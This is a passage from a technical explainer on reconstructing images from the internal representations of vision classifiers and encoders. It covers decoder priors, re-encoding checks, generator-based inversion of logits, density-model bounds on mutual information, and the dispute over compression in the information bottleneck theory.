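The average of all photographs, a nearly featureless grey, is a useful baseline. Two unrelated photographs are about √2 times as far from each other as either is from that average, so the grey picture would score roughly 71%. Reconstructions from the logits do better, but not by much.

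Given the logits, the decoder recovers mostly colour and the rough position of large objects. The pixel search, however, lost both in the late layers and returned flamingo parts in no fixed arrangement. The classifier was nearly the same in both experiments, so the difference comes from the prior. The search can return any smooth picture that matches, and many smooth pictures with several necks and beaks do. The decoder averages over pictures like those in ImageNet, and those that share a set of logits mostly have the bird in about the same place. A picture can match the logits without having its objects in the right place, but the logits narrow down the position considerably if the input is known to be an ordinary photograph. The earlier conclusion that the late layers contain little information about position therefore applies only under the smoothness prior.

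To find where the logits hold this detail, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to make a green version and a blue one, and computed the logits of each. They then gave the decoder all 1,000 logits, only the five largest with the rest set to zero, or everything except the five largest. With all the logits, the decoder reproduced the right colour each time. Removing the five largest made little difference, whereas keeping only those five lost most of the picture. Most of the information about the picture's appearance is therefore in the low scores for the hundreds of classes that the classifier rejects. This is plausible because a blue apple and a red one differ in how much they resemble many other things. But the test compares 995 logits with five, so it does not show that a small logit carries more information than a large one. Vectors with most entries set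 to zero are also unlike anything in the decoder's training data.

FC6, by contrast, seems to store most of its information in which of its 4,096 units are active. The units' values are zero or positive, and Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every positive value with the same constant, chosen to keep the vector's length. This left only the pattern of active and inactive units, which is at most 4,096 bits (512 bytes), yet the reconstructions hardly changed. Setting a random half of the units to zero did more damage, even though AlexNet was trained with dropout, which does the same thing. Removing the weaker half of the active units and making the rest equal did little damage. So the exact values seem to indicate which units matter most but add little else that this decoder can use. Autoencoders of the same design were very sensitive to such changes, so the on-off code comes from AlexNet's training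 rather than its architecture.

### Detail that comes from the decoder

Decoders recovered green grass from greyscale descriptors, which was one sign that a decoder supplies detail of its own. The same 2015 paper has further examples that are in some ways more instructive.

One of the descriptors, HOG, records the directions of edges in each small cell of the picture and rescales them, which should remove the overall brightness. The decoder nevertheless made dark regions dark and bright regions bright. Rescaling is never perfect, so a trace of the brightness might have survived. When Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by multiplying the input's pixel values by 10 and by 0.1, the reconstruction barely changed. They suggest that the decoder instead adds up edges across the picture (many steps from black to white in one direction probably lead to a bright region) and also draws on what the scene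 contains. They trained separate decoders for three different descriptors, and these usually agreed on the colours, including some that were wrong. Because the decoders had all learned from the same photographs, their agreement doesn't show that the information was in the representation.

Giving a decoder random feature vectors shows what prior it has learned. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each value independently from the range its unit normally takes. The decoders for the fully connected layers turned these vectors into somewhat realistic pictures. Decoders from the autoencoders, which had received richer codes in training, produced much less natural ones. When a representation contains less detail, its decoder apparently learns a stronger prior and so becomes better at inventing what is missing.

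Structure supplied by a decoder's learned prior can still be mistaken for information in the representation. *Do You Remember?* (2026) describes decoding pictures from the internal states of a language model that had received images. The reconstructions included the outline of a face, the position of the neck and the overall skin tone, but a control experiment showed that this structure came from the decoder's prior.

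Recolouring the input, the test suggested earlier for the green grass, can distinguish the two sources. The apple passes this test, because the blue version was reconstructed as blue and no prior learned from photographs favours blue apples. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) applied the test systematically to two newer networks. ViT is a classifier that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together, and DETR finds and labels the objects in a scene. The researchers recoloured objects in six ways, including turning them grey, and reconstructed the scenes from successive stages of each network.

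Reconstructions from ViT kept the false colours at every stage. In those from DETR, the false colours faded through the middle of the network and had almost vanished near the end, where stop signs were red and giraffes yellow whatever the colour of the input. Without the recolouring, the red stop sign would have looked like an accurate reconstruction. A separate test that used no decoder supports the result, since recolouring whole pictures lowered ViT's accuracy but left DETR's performance unchanged.

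Rathjens and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift towards typical colours and shapes. The drift remained after they retrained DETR as an ImageNet classifier, so the task was not responsible. Removing the later blocks of the convolutional network at DETR's input reduced it. They conclude that this part of the architecture is a major cause, though perhaps not the only one.

### Why averages fail the re-encoding check

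The average of all images that share a representation doesn't necessarily have that representation itself. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox used AlexNet to measure how far off it is. For each method, the table gives the pixel distance between the reconstruction and the original picture, then the distance between the re-encoded reconstruction and the target representation. Both are percentages of the average distance between two unrelated photographs.

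| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| 2015 decoder, squared error | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| Deeper decoder, squared error | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| Deeper decoder, three-part loss | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The deeper squared-error decoder has the lowest pixel error of any method at FC6, but its pictures re-encode to representations 79% as far from the target as a random photograph's. The pixel search produces pictures that re-encode more closely but have higher pixel error. At CONV5 their pixel error is no lower than a uniform grey picture's, even though they visibly resemble the photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain such cases with the example of a pattern of black and white stripes. A reconstruction that shifts the pattern by one stripe gets every pixel completely wrong, while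 plain grey is off by only half as much at each pixel and so has a lower error.

Rathjens and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Swin, another transformer classifier. They compared a decoder trained end to end with a chain of smaller decoders, each undoing one stage of the network. When reconstructing images from the last stage, the end-to-end decoder had the lower pixel error (0.018 against 0.029), but Swin correctly labelled only 17% of that decoder's images, against 46% of the chain's. The end-to-end decoder tends to fill in what is missing with grey, which limits the squared error but removes what the classifier would need.

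The 2016 decoder has a loss with three parts, which compare its output x̂ with the original x:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{feat}} \lVert C(\hat{x}) - C(x) \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_{\text{adv}} \log D(\hat{x}) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{img}} \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2$$

C is a fixed network, here AlexNet up to CONV5, so the feature term penalizes small shifts of detail less than a pixel comparison would. D is a discriminator, a network that trains alongside the decoder and estimates the probability that a picture is a real photograph. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The discriminator term trains the decoder to produce pictures that D rates as likely to be real.

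Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the loss terms in turn. With the pixel term alone, the pictures were blurred. Adding only the discriminator made them sharp but wrong, since any natural-looking picture that roughly matches the blurred one will satisfy both terms. Without the discriminator, the pictures were full of noise. Using all three terms increased the pixel error but reduced the re-encoding error at FC6 from 79% to 48%, which is still far from a match.

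### A generator controlled by the logits

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, argued that earlier reconstructions from logits looked poor because the decoders were weak, not because the logits had lost the detail. They replaced the three-part loss with a single adversarial loss and used the much stronger generator from BigGAN, a network designed to produce ImageNet-like pictures of a requested class. They gave this generator all 1,000 logits instead of a class label.

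The generator G starts from a vector n of 120 random numbers, which add variety to its output, and builds up an image of 64 by 64 pixels in stages. At each stage, it standardises the values in each channel (one of its parallel feature maps) to mean zero and standard deviation one, then multiplies them by γ(h) and adds β(h). Small networks compute γ and β from the logits h, so the logits affect the image at every scale.

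The discriminator scores a picture and a set of logits together:

$$D(x, h) = (w_1 + W_2 h)^\top \Psi(x)$$

Ψ(x) is a vector of features that a deep network extracts from the picture. Its product with the learned vector w₁ measures how real the picture looks, whatever the logits. Its product with W₂h measures whether the picture fits these particular logits. Researchers call this a projection discriminator, because it projects the features onto a direction that depends on the condition. The two networks minimise

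$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(-1, D(G(h,n),h)) - \min(1, D(x,h))\right], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[D(G(h,n),h)\right]$$

The discriminator's loss falls as its scores for real pairs rise to 1 and its scores for generated pairs fall to −1, but scores beyond those limits don't reduce the loss further. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator's scores for generated pairs rise. Neither loss compares pixels or passes the generated picture back through the classifier, so the generator learns to match its pictures to the logits only as far as the discriminator has learned which pictures go with which logits.

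Teterwak and colleagues inverted three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a robust one of the same architecture, and Inception-V3. They also retrained the 2016 decoder on the robust network's logits. Then they showed four people an original image and two reconstructions and asked which reconstruction was closer to the original, using 64 images for each comparison. Participants chose the new method's reconstructions over the 2016 decoder's in 87.5% of judgements, and the robust ResNet's over the standard one's in 76.5%. They chose the standard ResNet's over Inception's in 52.7% (135 of 256), a difference that chance could easily explain.

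Four people is a small sample, but the two large margins are hard to attribute to chance. LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance, compares two pictures using the features of a trained network. It gave the same result for the robust ResNet (0.314 against 0.376, where lower is closer), but scored the 2016 decoder slightly better than the new one, at 0.309. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the older decoder's training, which minimised a measure very similar to LPIPS.

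### Better gradients or more information

The comparison between the robust and the standard ResNet settles a question that the pixel search left open. Engstrom and colleagues had found that the search produces recognisable pictures from robust classifiers but not from standard ones. The robust classifier's representation might contain more information about the picture, or its gradients might just guide the search better. A pixel search can't distinguish these explanations because it reaches the representation only by following gradients.

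The generator never uses the classifier's gradients. Its only information about the picture comes from the logits, so if it does better with the robust network's logits, they must hold more information that it can use. A standard network's logits could in principle hold just as much, but in differences too small for any decoder to pick up. Even so, a better result with the robust network's logits means that the gradient explanation is insufficient. Two other observations also suggest that these logits hold more usable information. Changing the random numbers n while keeping the logits fixed altered the pictures much less for the robust network. The robust network's decoder also did much better on small photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing from other datasets, none of which it had trained on.

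Varying n should change only what the logits do not determine. For both ResNets, the changes were mainly small differences in shape, pose, size and position. The images were often mirrored left to right but never upside down, which fits the standard practice of adding horizontally flipped photographs to a classifier's training data. The generator also did not always produce the right number of objects, such as hockey players. These images are samples only in a loose sense. Dosovitskiy and Brox pointed out in 2016 that the training data contain one image per representation, so training does not require a decoder to produce others. Teterwak and colleagues also warn that the generator will miss any variation that the discriminator has not learned to detect.

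These reconstructions also show the effect of the prior. When photographs were rotated by 90 degrees before the logits were computed, the decoder reproduced the textures fairly well but badly distorted the animals. The classifier, the decoder, or both had been trained on very few images of animals on their sides.

Adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so training does not require that constant to carry any information about the image. For the robust ResNet, however, Teterwak and colleagues found that shifting the logits by up to 0.3 in either direction changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. When they brightened photographs and computed their logits, the best-fitting shift rose with the brightness. This relationship was much weaker in the standard network.

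### Misclassified images

Teterwak and colleagues found that reconstructions from the robust network's logits were about as faithful for photographs it had labelled wrongly as for the others, and the true object was still recognisable. If the network called a dog a cat, for example, the reconstruction usually did not look more like a cat. The researchers infer that the classifier represents these pictures correctly and that the mistakes come from badly placed decision boundaries, the dividing lines between classes.

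The observation is interesting, but the inference is doubtful when applied to logits. A classifier picks the class with the largest logit. That rule is fixed and involves no learned boundary, so any error must already be present in the logits. Learned boundaries could cause the error only in the step that computes the logits from the layer before, and the experiment did not invert that earlier layer. The apple test also suggests a simpler explanation. If most visual detail lies outside the few largest logits, a decoder can reconstruct the image faithfully even when the largest logit is wrong, regardless of what caused the error.

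A re-encoding check in the paper's supplement weakens the case further. Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of 500 photographs from 50 classes back through the classifier and counted how often the label stayed the same.

| Classifier | Originals labelled correctly | Originals labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
| Standard ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

With 1,000 classes, 54% is far above chance. But keeping the label is easier than matching the logits, and almost half of the reconstructions fail to keep it even when the original was an easy case. For the wrongly labelled photographs, about two thirds of the reconstructions no longer produce the mistake they are supposed to explain. Whatever misled the classifier is often missing from the reconstruction, perhaps because the generator has replaced it with something more typical. Some of the gap between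 the columns probably arises simply because pictures that the classifier gets wrong tend to be close calls, so a small mismatch is enough to change the label. A faithful-looking reconstruction is good evidence that the logits hold the appearance of the object, but poor evidence about why the label was wrong.

Other kinds of error do show up in reconstructions. Teterwak and colleagues altered photographs very slightly to fool the classifier. With the standard network, the reconstruction of a fire engine had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. The robust network's reconstructions stayed about as good as before. Rathjens and colleagues traced DETR's mistakes from stage to stage. Objects that the network missed, such as a bicycle and some potted plants, gradually faded and were absent from the late reconstructions. When it reported an object that was not there,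 the late reconstructions shifted towards the wrong class, and in one scene a second fire hydrant appeared. The researchers examined 200 randomly chosen errors and found further support for both patterns, so in DETR, at least, the representation changes along with the answer.

### Comparing encoders, and turning colours in feature space

Most recent work of this kind inverts image encoders, which turn a picture into features for other systems to use rather than naming classes themselves. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction quality to measure how much of a picture an encoder retains. It mainly compares SigLIP, which Google trained only to match pictures with their captions, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of pictures and produce matching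 outputs for different views of the same picture.

Allakhverdov and colleagues go back to plain squared error to train their decoder, using 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection. The decoder has four transformer blocks, followed by layers that enlarge their output to full image size. The encoder's features form a grid with 768 numbers at each position, and each of these vectors is rescaled to length one before decoding. To score a reconstruction, they run it and the original through a separate encoder, either CLIP or a large SigLIP2, and compare the two outputs. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 features scored best at all four resolutions tested, with either scoring encoder (p < 0.01 each time).

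They then ranked a wider set of encoders and singled out InternViT, SigLIP2 and SAM (a network for outlining objects) at high input resolutions for their good reconstructions. This ranking reflects both how the encoders were trained and how large their representations are, a problem that comparing SigLIP with SigLIP2 avoids. For example, SAM divides a picture into 4,096 positions and the basic CLIP models into 196, so SAM has about 21 times as many numbers to describe the same scene.

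Such rankings also depend on the decoder and the score. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained decoders on frozen encoders, using perceptual and adversarial losses, to generate images from the encoders' features. They scored the results with FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures (lower is better). MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53. All three beat SD-VAE, an encoder and decoder built for reconstruction, which scored 0.62. But with DINOv2's features unchanged, a larger decoder improved the score from 0.58 to 0.49, so the score partly reflects the decoder.

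FID does not compare each picture with its own original, either. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026), DINOv2's reconstructions beat SD-VAE's on FID but are clearly further from their originals on LPIPS (0.255 against 0.14), so they look realistic but differ slightly from the images they are meant to reproduce. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes features of this kind as often lacking colour and texture. Other layers of the encoder may still hold the missing detail. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), Singh, Zheng and colleagues added up the outputs of the last several layers instead of using only the final one, which greatly improved reconstruction without making the features any larger.

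Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their decoder to study how features store colour. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and computed the features before and after. They then looked for a single matrix Q that turns the feature vector f at any position into the vector f* at the same position in the swapped picture:

$$\min_Q \sum \lVert Q f - f^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } Q^\top Q = I \text{ and } QQ = I$$

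The condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. QQ = I requires that applying Q twice changes nothing, just as swapping two channels twice restores the picture. They speak of rotations, but a matrix that meets both conditions is in general a reflection, which keeps some directions as they are and reverses others. They applied Q to the features of new photographs and decoded the results. The decoded images were nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose channels had been swapped before encoding.

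The conditions were almost unnecessary. When they fitted an unrestricted matrix by ordinary regression, its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, still clustered near +1 and −1. A matrix for dimming the blue channel by 10% also had the expected eigenvalues, either 1 or smaller in magnitude. Applying it twelve times, which should leave 0.9¹² or 28% of the blue, gave pictures with most of the blue gone. The decoder was not used to fit these matrices and was trained on other photographs, so it could not have learned to produce the effect. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* reports the same kinds of colour edit and uses vision-language models to confirm that the colours of objects in the reconstructions had changed.

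This is good evidence that the encoder keeps colour and stores it in a simple, linear form. Raw pixels would pass the same test, though, so the result isn't evidence of anything more abstract. Swapping red and blue in a patch of pixels is itself a reflection, which leaves two thirds of the directions unchanged and reverses the remaining third.

Adding colour to grey pictures requires more information from the features, because the right colour depends on what the object is. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted one matrix from the features of grey photographs to those of the coloured originals, and on new pictures it gave plausible colours to skin, trees, grass and sky. A single matrix applied to pixels could not do this, so the features must separate grass from sky in a way that a linear map can use. However, the decoder learned from colour photographs, as the decoders of 2015 did, and may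 be adding some of the colour. Comparing the mapped features with those of the real colour photograph would show how much the matrix contributes without involving a decoder.

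## Estimating the full distribution of inputs with a density model

For each representation, a decoder trained on squared error returns a single average picture, and a GAN generator may leave out some of the variety in the preimage. In 2018, Nash and colleagues trained networks to estimate the whole distribution p(x|h), which gives the probability of every possible picture x given the representation h. Samples from this distribution show which details of the picture the representation doesn't determine. The probabilities can also be used to estimate how much information the representation holds.

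### One prediction for each colour value

A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 32 by 32 pixels, but its 3,072 colour values can combine in 256^3,072 ways, far too many to list with a probability for each. An autoregressive density model divides the task into small predictions. It puts the values in a fixed order and predicts each one from the representation and the values before it:

$$p_\theta(x \mid h) = \prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, h)$$

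Here θ denotes the density model's weights. Any distribution can be written in this form by the chain rule of probability, so only the individual predictions are approximate.

In the two-pixel picture with a total brightness of 3, the first prediction gives each value of x1 a probability of 1/4. If x1 is 0, the second prediction gives x2 = 3 a probability of 1. Multiplying the two gives 1/4 for each of the four members of the preimage and zero for every other picture. To sample a picture, we draw x1 first and then draw x2 given x1.

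*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) describes the network that Nash and colleagues used. It predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, going row by row from top left to bottom right, and its convolutions leave out the current pixel and all later ones. During training it computes all the predictions in parallel, because the complete picture is available. Sampling is much slower, because the network must generate each pixel before it can predict the next.

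For each colour value, the network outputs the centres μ, widths s and weights π of several bell-shaped curves called logistic distributions. The probability of a value v is the area under the combined curve within half a unit of v:

$$P(x_i = v) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{v + 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{v - 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

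With more than one curve, the network can give high probability to both dark and bright values of a pixel and low probability to the greys in between. Nash and colleagues used ten curves for colour photographs, but for handwritten digits they had the network output a separate probability for each of the 256 pixel values, which worked much better.

The density model conditions on the representation h by adding offsets to its feature maps. For a fully connected layer or the logits, a learned matrix converts h into one offset for each feature map, and the density model adds these offsets in every block of layers. A convolutional layer's representation has a spatial layout, so the density model resizes it to match its own feature maps and adds a different offset at each position. Each layer of each classifier needs its own density model.

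Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the real picture:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid h)\right]$$

If the model gives the real picture a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The model therefore has to spread its probability over every picture that the representation doesn't rule out.

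### Squared error as a special case

Nash and colleagues point out that the squared-error decoder is already a density model of a very restricted kind. Suppose p(x|h) is a Gaussian centred on the decoder's output f(h), with the same variance s² for each of the D pixel values and no correlation between them (a spherical Gaussian). Then

$$-\log p_\theta(x \mid h) = \frac{\lVert x - f(h) \rVert^2}{2 s^2} + \frac{D}{2} \log(2 \pi s^2)$$

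When s is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is proportional to the squared error, so minimising this loss gives the same decoder as minimising squared error.

Squared error assumes a Gaussian in which x1 and x2 vary independently. For a total of 3, the Gaussian is centred on (1.5, 1.5), and drawing a low value for x1 does not raise x2. A sample from this model is the blurred average plus random noise. An autoregressive model can represent the dependence between x1 and x2 because it predicts x2 after x1 is fixed.

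### A lower bound on the mutual information

The mutual information is I(x;h) = H(x) − H(x|h). Nobody can compute H(x|h) for photographs, because the true p(x|h) is unknown, but the density model's loss is easy to measure on test pictures. To relate the two, multiply and divide by the true probability inside the logarithm:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x \mid h)] = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid h)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid h)}{p_\theta(x \mid h)}\right]$$

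The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is H(x|h). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, averaged over representations. A divergence of this kind is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(x|h), and

$$I(x;h) \ge H(x) - \left(-\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x \mid h)]\right)$$

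The gap between the two sides is the average divergence, so it depends only on how good the density model is. Suppose the four two-pixel pictures with a total of 3 are equally likely, but the model gives probability 0.4 to each of the smooth ones, (1,2) and (2,1), and 0.1 to each of (0,3) and (3,0). Its cross-entropy is 2.32 bits instead of 2, so the bound is 0.32 bits too low at that value of h.

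The gap can be much bigger for real photographs. Salimans and colleagues reached 2.92 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10, or about 9,000 bits per picture. When they also gave the network the class label, the figure worsened slightly to 2.94. A label with ten possible values can remove at most 3.3 bits of uncertainty about a picture and cannot add any, yet the measured value rose by about 60 bits per picture. They attribute this to overfitting, which was harder to avoid with the label. So an apparent difference of a few dozen bits can come from how the density model was trained.

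Nash and colleagues report only the negative cross-entropy, since H(x) is the same for every layer and cancels when they compare layers. The gap between each density model's cross-entropy and the true conditional entropy does not cancel, so a difference between two layers reflects both how much information they contain and how well their density models learned. Nash and colleagues mention that another density model could estimate H(x), which would give an absolute figure for the mutual information. But that model would overestimate H(x), so the figure would no longer be guaranteed to stay at or below the true mutual information.

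### Samples from four layers

The classifiers in these experiments were small even for 2018. Each had two convolutional layers (CONV1 and CONV2) with rectifiers and pooling, a fully connected layer of 256 units (FC3) and ten logits. They classified 99.6% of test images correctly on MNIST, 93.3% on SVHN and 81.6% on CIFAR-10.

Samples from CONV1 are almost indistinguishable from the original pictures. At CONV2 the fine details vary from sample to sample, but the positions, styles and colours of objects stay the same. The samples vary much more at FC3, especially for CIFAR-10, but they keep the colours, scene textures and structure of objects. On MNIST, even the ten logits preserve the slant and style of the handwriting, so a classifier can evidently reach 99.6% accuracy on that dataset without strong invariance to these details.

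The estimated information falls from layer to layer too, but by far the largest drop comes between CONV1 and CONV2, where the samples look almost the same. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. An experiment by Salimans and colleagues supports this. They limited each prediction to a small block of nearby pixels, 15 wide and 8 high, and the resulting pictures had no coherent overall structure. The loss rose only from 2.92 to 3.03 bits per value, about 340 bits out of 9,000, so by this measure whether a picture shows a recognisable object matters far less than its exact texture.

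Part of the drop may also come from the density models. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Nash and colleagues trained the CONV1 models with a dropout rate of 0.1, which switches off a random tenth of certain units at each training step. They trained all the other models with a rate of 0.5. On those two datasets, CONV1 and CONV2 therefore differ in the density model's dropout rate as well as in the layer.

They also ran a re-encoding check on 500 test pictures from each dataset. The table gives the average distance from the target representation for the nearest training picture, one random sample, and the closest of ten samples. The scale differs between layers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

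| Dataset and layer | Nearest training picture | One sample | Closest of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CONV1 | 0.0125 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| MNIST, CONV2 | 0.0495 | 0.0165 | 0.0140 |
| MNIST, FC3 | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| SVHN, CONV1 | 0.0535 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| SVHN, CONV2 | 0.0674 | 0.0280 | 0.0243 |
| SVHN, FC3 | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10, CONV1 | 0.0411 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
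| CIFAR-10, CONV2 | 0.0956 | 0.0643 | 0.0573 |
| CIFAR-10, FC3 | 0.528 | 0.739 | 0.579 |

The samples for the convolutional layers match the target well. At FC3, a single sample is further from the target than the nearest training picture on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 even the best of ten samples is further away (0.579 against 0.528). The comparison favours the training set, which offers 50,000 candidates against ten, but a sample from the true p(x|h) would have a distance of zero.

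The fraction of samples that pass the check sets a minimum for the gap in the bound. If the model gives the preimage of h a total probability of q, the divergence at h is at least −log₂ q bits. When one sample in a thousand lands in the preimage, the gap is at least about 10 bits. Ten bits is a tiny fraction of the 9,000 bits in a CIFAR-10 picture, so a density model can have an excellent loss even when almost all its samples fail the check. The loss severely penalises leaving out pictures that belong in the preimage, but barely penalises adding ones that don't.

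Some of the variety in the CIFAR-10 samples at FC3 must therefore come from the density model rather than the classifier's invariances. Features that the samples share are stronger evidence about the classifier, provided that they change with the input, as the apple's colour did in the decoder experiments.

### Position lost, handwriting kept

A classifier's designer may want to know whether a change to the architecture produces the intended invariance. Nash and colleagues tested this for global pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map and discards its location. They used affNIST, which consists of MNIST digits randomly shifted, rotated, stretched and skewed on a 40-by-40-pixel canvas. The bounds in the table are for FC3 and are negative because they leave out the constant H(x).

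| Classifier | Accuracy | Relative bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no global pooling | 98.7% | −699.55 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 98.9% | −704.01 |
| Fully connected | 95.0% | −715.17 |

By this estimate, global pooling discards roughly 4.5 nats (6.4 bits), enough to pick one of about 86 equally likely positions. That is plausible for the location of a digit on such a canvas. But the estimate is the difference between two numbers near 700, each with an unknown gap, and a 1% error in either would be larger than that difference.

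The samples are more convincing. When the network uses global pooling, the digit appears in a different place in each sample but keeps its style and angle of rotation, whereas without global pooling it stays in place. The squared-error decoder can't show this, because for the network with global pooling it averages over all the positions and returns a blur. It would also return a blur if the network had discarded the style and angle.

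The fully connected network has the lowest bound and the lowest accuracy of the three, and its samples keep the digit's position, which doesn't affect the label. It seems to have discarded more information than the others while retaining this irrelevant detail. The total number of nats is therefore a poor guide to whether a representation suits its task.

### The dispute over compression

Some researchers have given that total a much larger role. The information bottleneck theory treats a good representation as one that keeps what matters for the label y and as little else about the input as possible. Formally, it minimises

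$$I(x;h) - \beta\, I(h;y)$$

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth relative to a bit about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training moves networks towards this optimum by itself. Their inputs were strings of 12 zeros and ones, 4,096 patterns in all, and the network's units used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred.

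Information about the label rose during a first phase of a few hundred passes through the data, and information about the input fell during a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this fall compression and attribute it to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. They believe compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

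Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019; conference version 2018), then changed one factor at a time. When they replaced tanh with rectifiers, the compression phase disappeared. When they removed the randomness by computing every update from the full dataset, tanh networks compressed just as before. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted, and some linear networks performed well on new data without compressing.

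Their explanation needs only a single unit whose input x has a bell-shaped distribution and whose output is tanh(wx). While the weight w is small, the outputs cluster near zero and fill few bins. As w grows, the outputs spread out and the measured information rises. Once w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the outputs fill only the two end bins and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. A rectifier's output has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading as w grows. Weights normally grow during training, which is enough to make the measured information rise and then fall in tanh networks.

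The result depends on the bins, which are part of the measurement rather than the network. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over the units' inputs instead of their outputs, most layers of the same tanh network no longer showed compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed that the choice of bins can determine whether the results support the theory.

Nash and colleagues addressed the dispute with a method that needs no bins. They trained density models on the MNIST classifier, which uses rectifiers, after 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates. In every layer the bound rose and then fell considerably, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby would predict and contrary to what Saxe and colleagues found for rectifiers. The bound was much higher throughout for a second classifier, which they deliberately overfitted by training it on 100 pictures without dropout.

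They suggest that the disagreement may come from the estimators Saxe and colleagues used, which work badly for large layers. Saxe and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because they also found no compression in linear networks where they could calculate the information exactly for a given amount of added noise. The overfitted classifier is suggestive, but it is a single case and differs from the normal one in both dropout and training data.

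In *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, Darlow and Storkey (2020) used the same method on a larger network. They divided 270,000 small photographs into three equal sets, one each for training the network, training the density models and measuring the result. From its peak to the end of training, the estimate fell by 267 nats in the second of the four layers they tracked, 120 in the third and 67 in the fourth. Over this period, samples for a picture of a horse still showed the horse, but their backgrounds became more varied.

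Darlow and Storkey then trained the same architecture as an autoencoder, whose only task is to reproduce its input. The estimate fell there too, which is strange because an autoencoder has no irrelevant information to discard. Its decoder was presumably getting better at recovering the picture from those layers while PixelCNN++ was getting worse. Darlow and Storkey suggest that the network gives up some information to make the rest easier for its decoder to use, but the layers may instead have kept the information in a form that PixelCNN++ could not use.

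### Why the true value may never change

If a network never maps two different inputs to the same vector h, then h determines the input x exactly, so H(x|h) is zero and the mutual information I(x;h) equals H(x). Training can't change the mutual information unless it makes the network map different inputs to the same vector.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that when the inputs come from a finite list, a network with tanh or any other strictly increasing activation function has zero probability of mapping two different inputs to the same activations if its weights are chosen at random. (Language models have the same property.) In the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied, the true information about the input would therefore be 12 bits throughout. Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by using bins as fine as the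 computer's number format. Most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest ones dipped, near the end of training.

A new representation of the two-pixel picture shows how an estimate can move while the true value stays still. Let

$$h = x_1 + 0.01\, x_2$$

The 16 pictures give 16 different values of h, from 0 to 3.03, so the mutual information is 4 bits. If differences smaller than 0.1 cannot be detected, the values form four groups, one for each value of x1. The information about x2 is then lost, which leaves 2 bits. If training changed the coefficient of x2 from 0.01 to 0.25, neighbouring values would be 0.25 apart and all 4 bits would be detectable. The estimate would double even though the representation determines the picture exactly in both cases.

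The objection is weaker for rectifiers, because a rectifier gives zero for every negative input and so can produce the same output for different pictures. Computers also store numbers with limited precision. Ten logits at 32 bits each hold at most 320 bits, while a density model needs about 9,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the logits of such a classifier must lose information. The wide early layers can hold far more. The experiments of Nash and colleagues don't show whether the fall during training came from different pictures producing identical outputs or from differences that became too small for PixelCNN++ to use.

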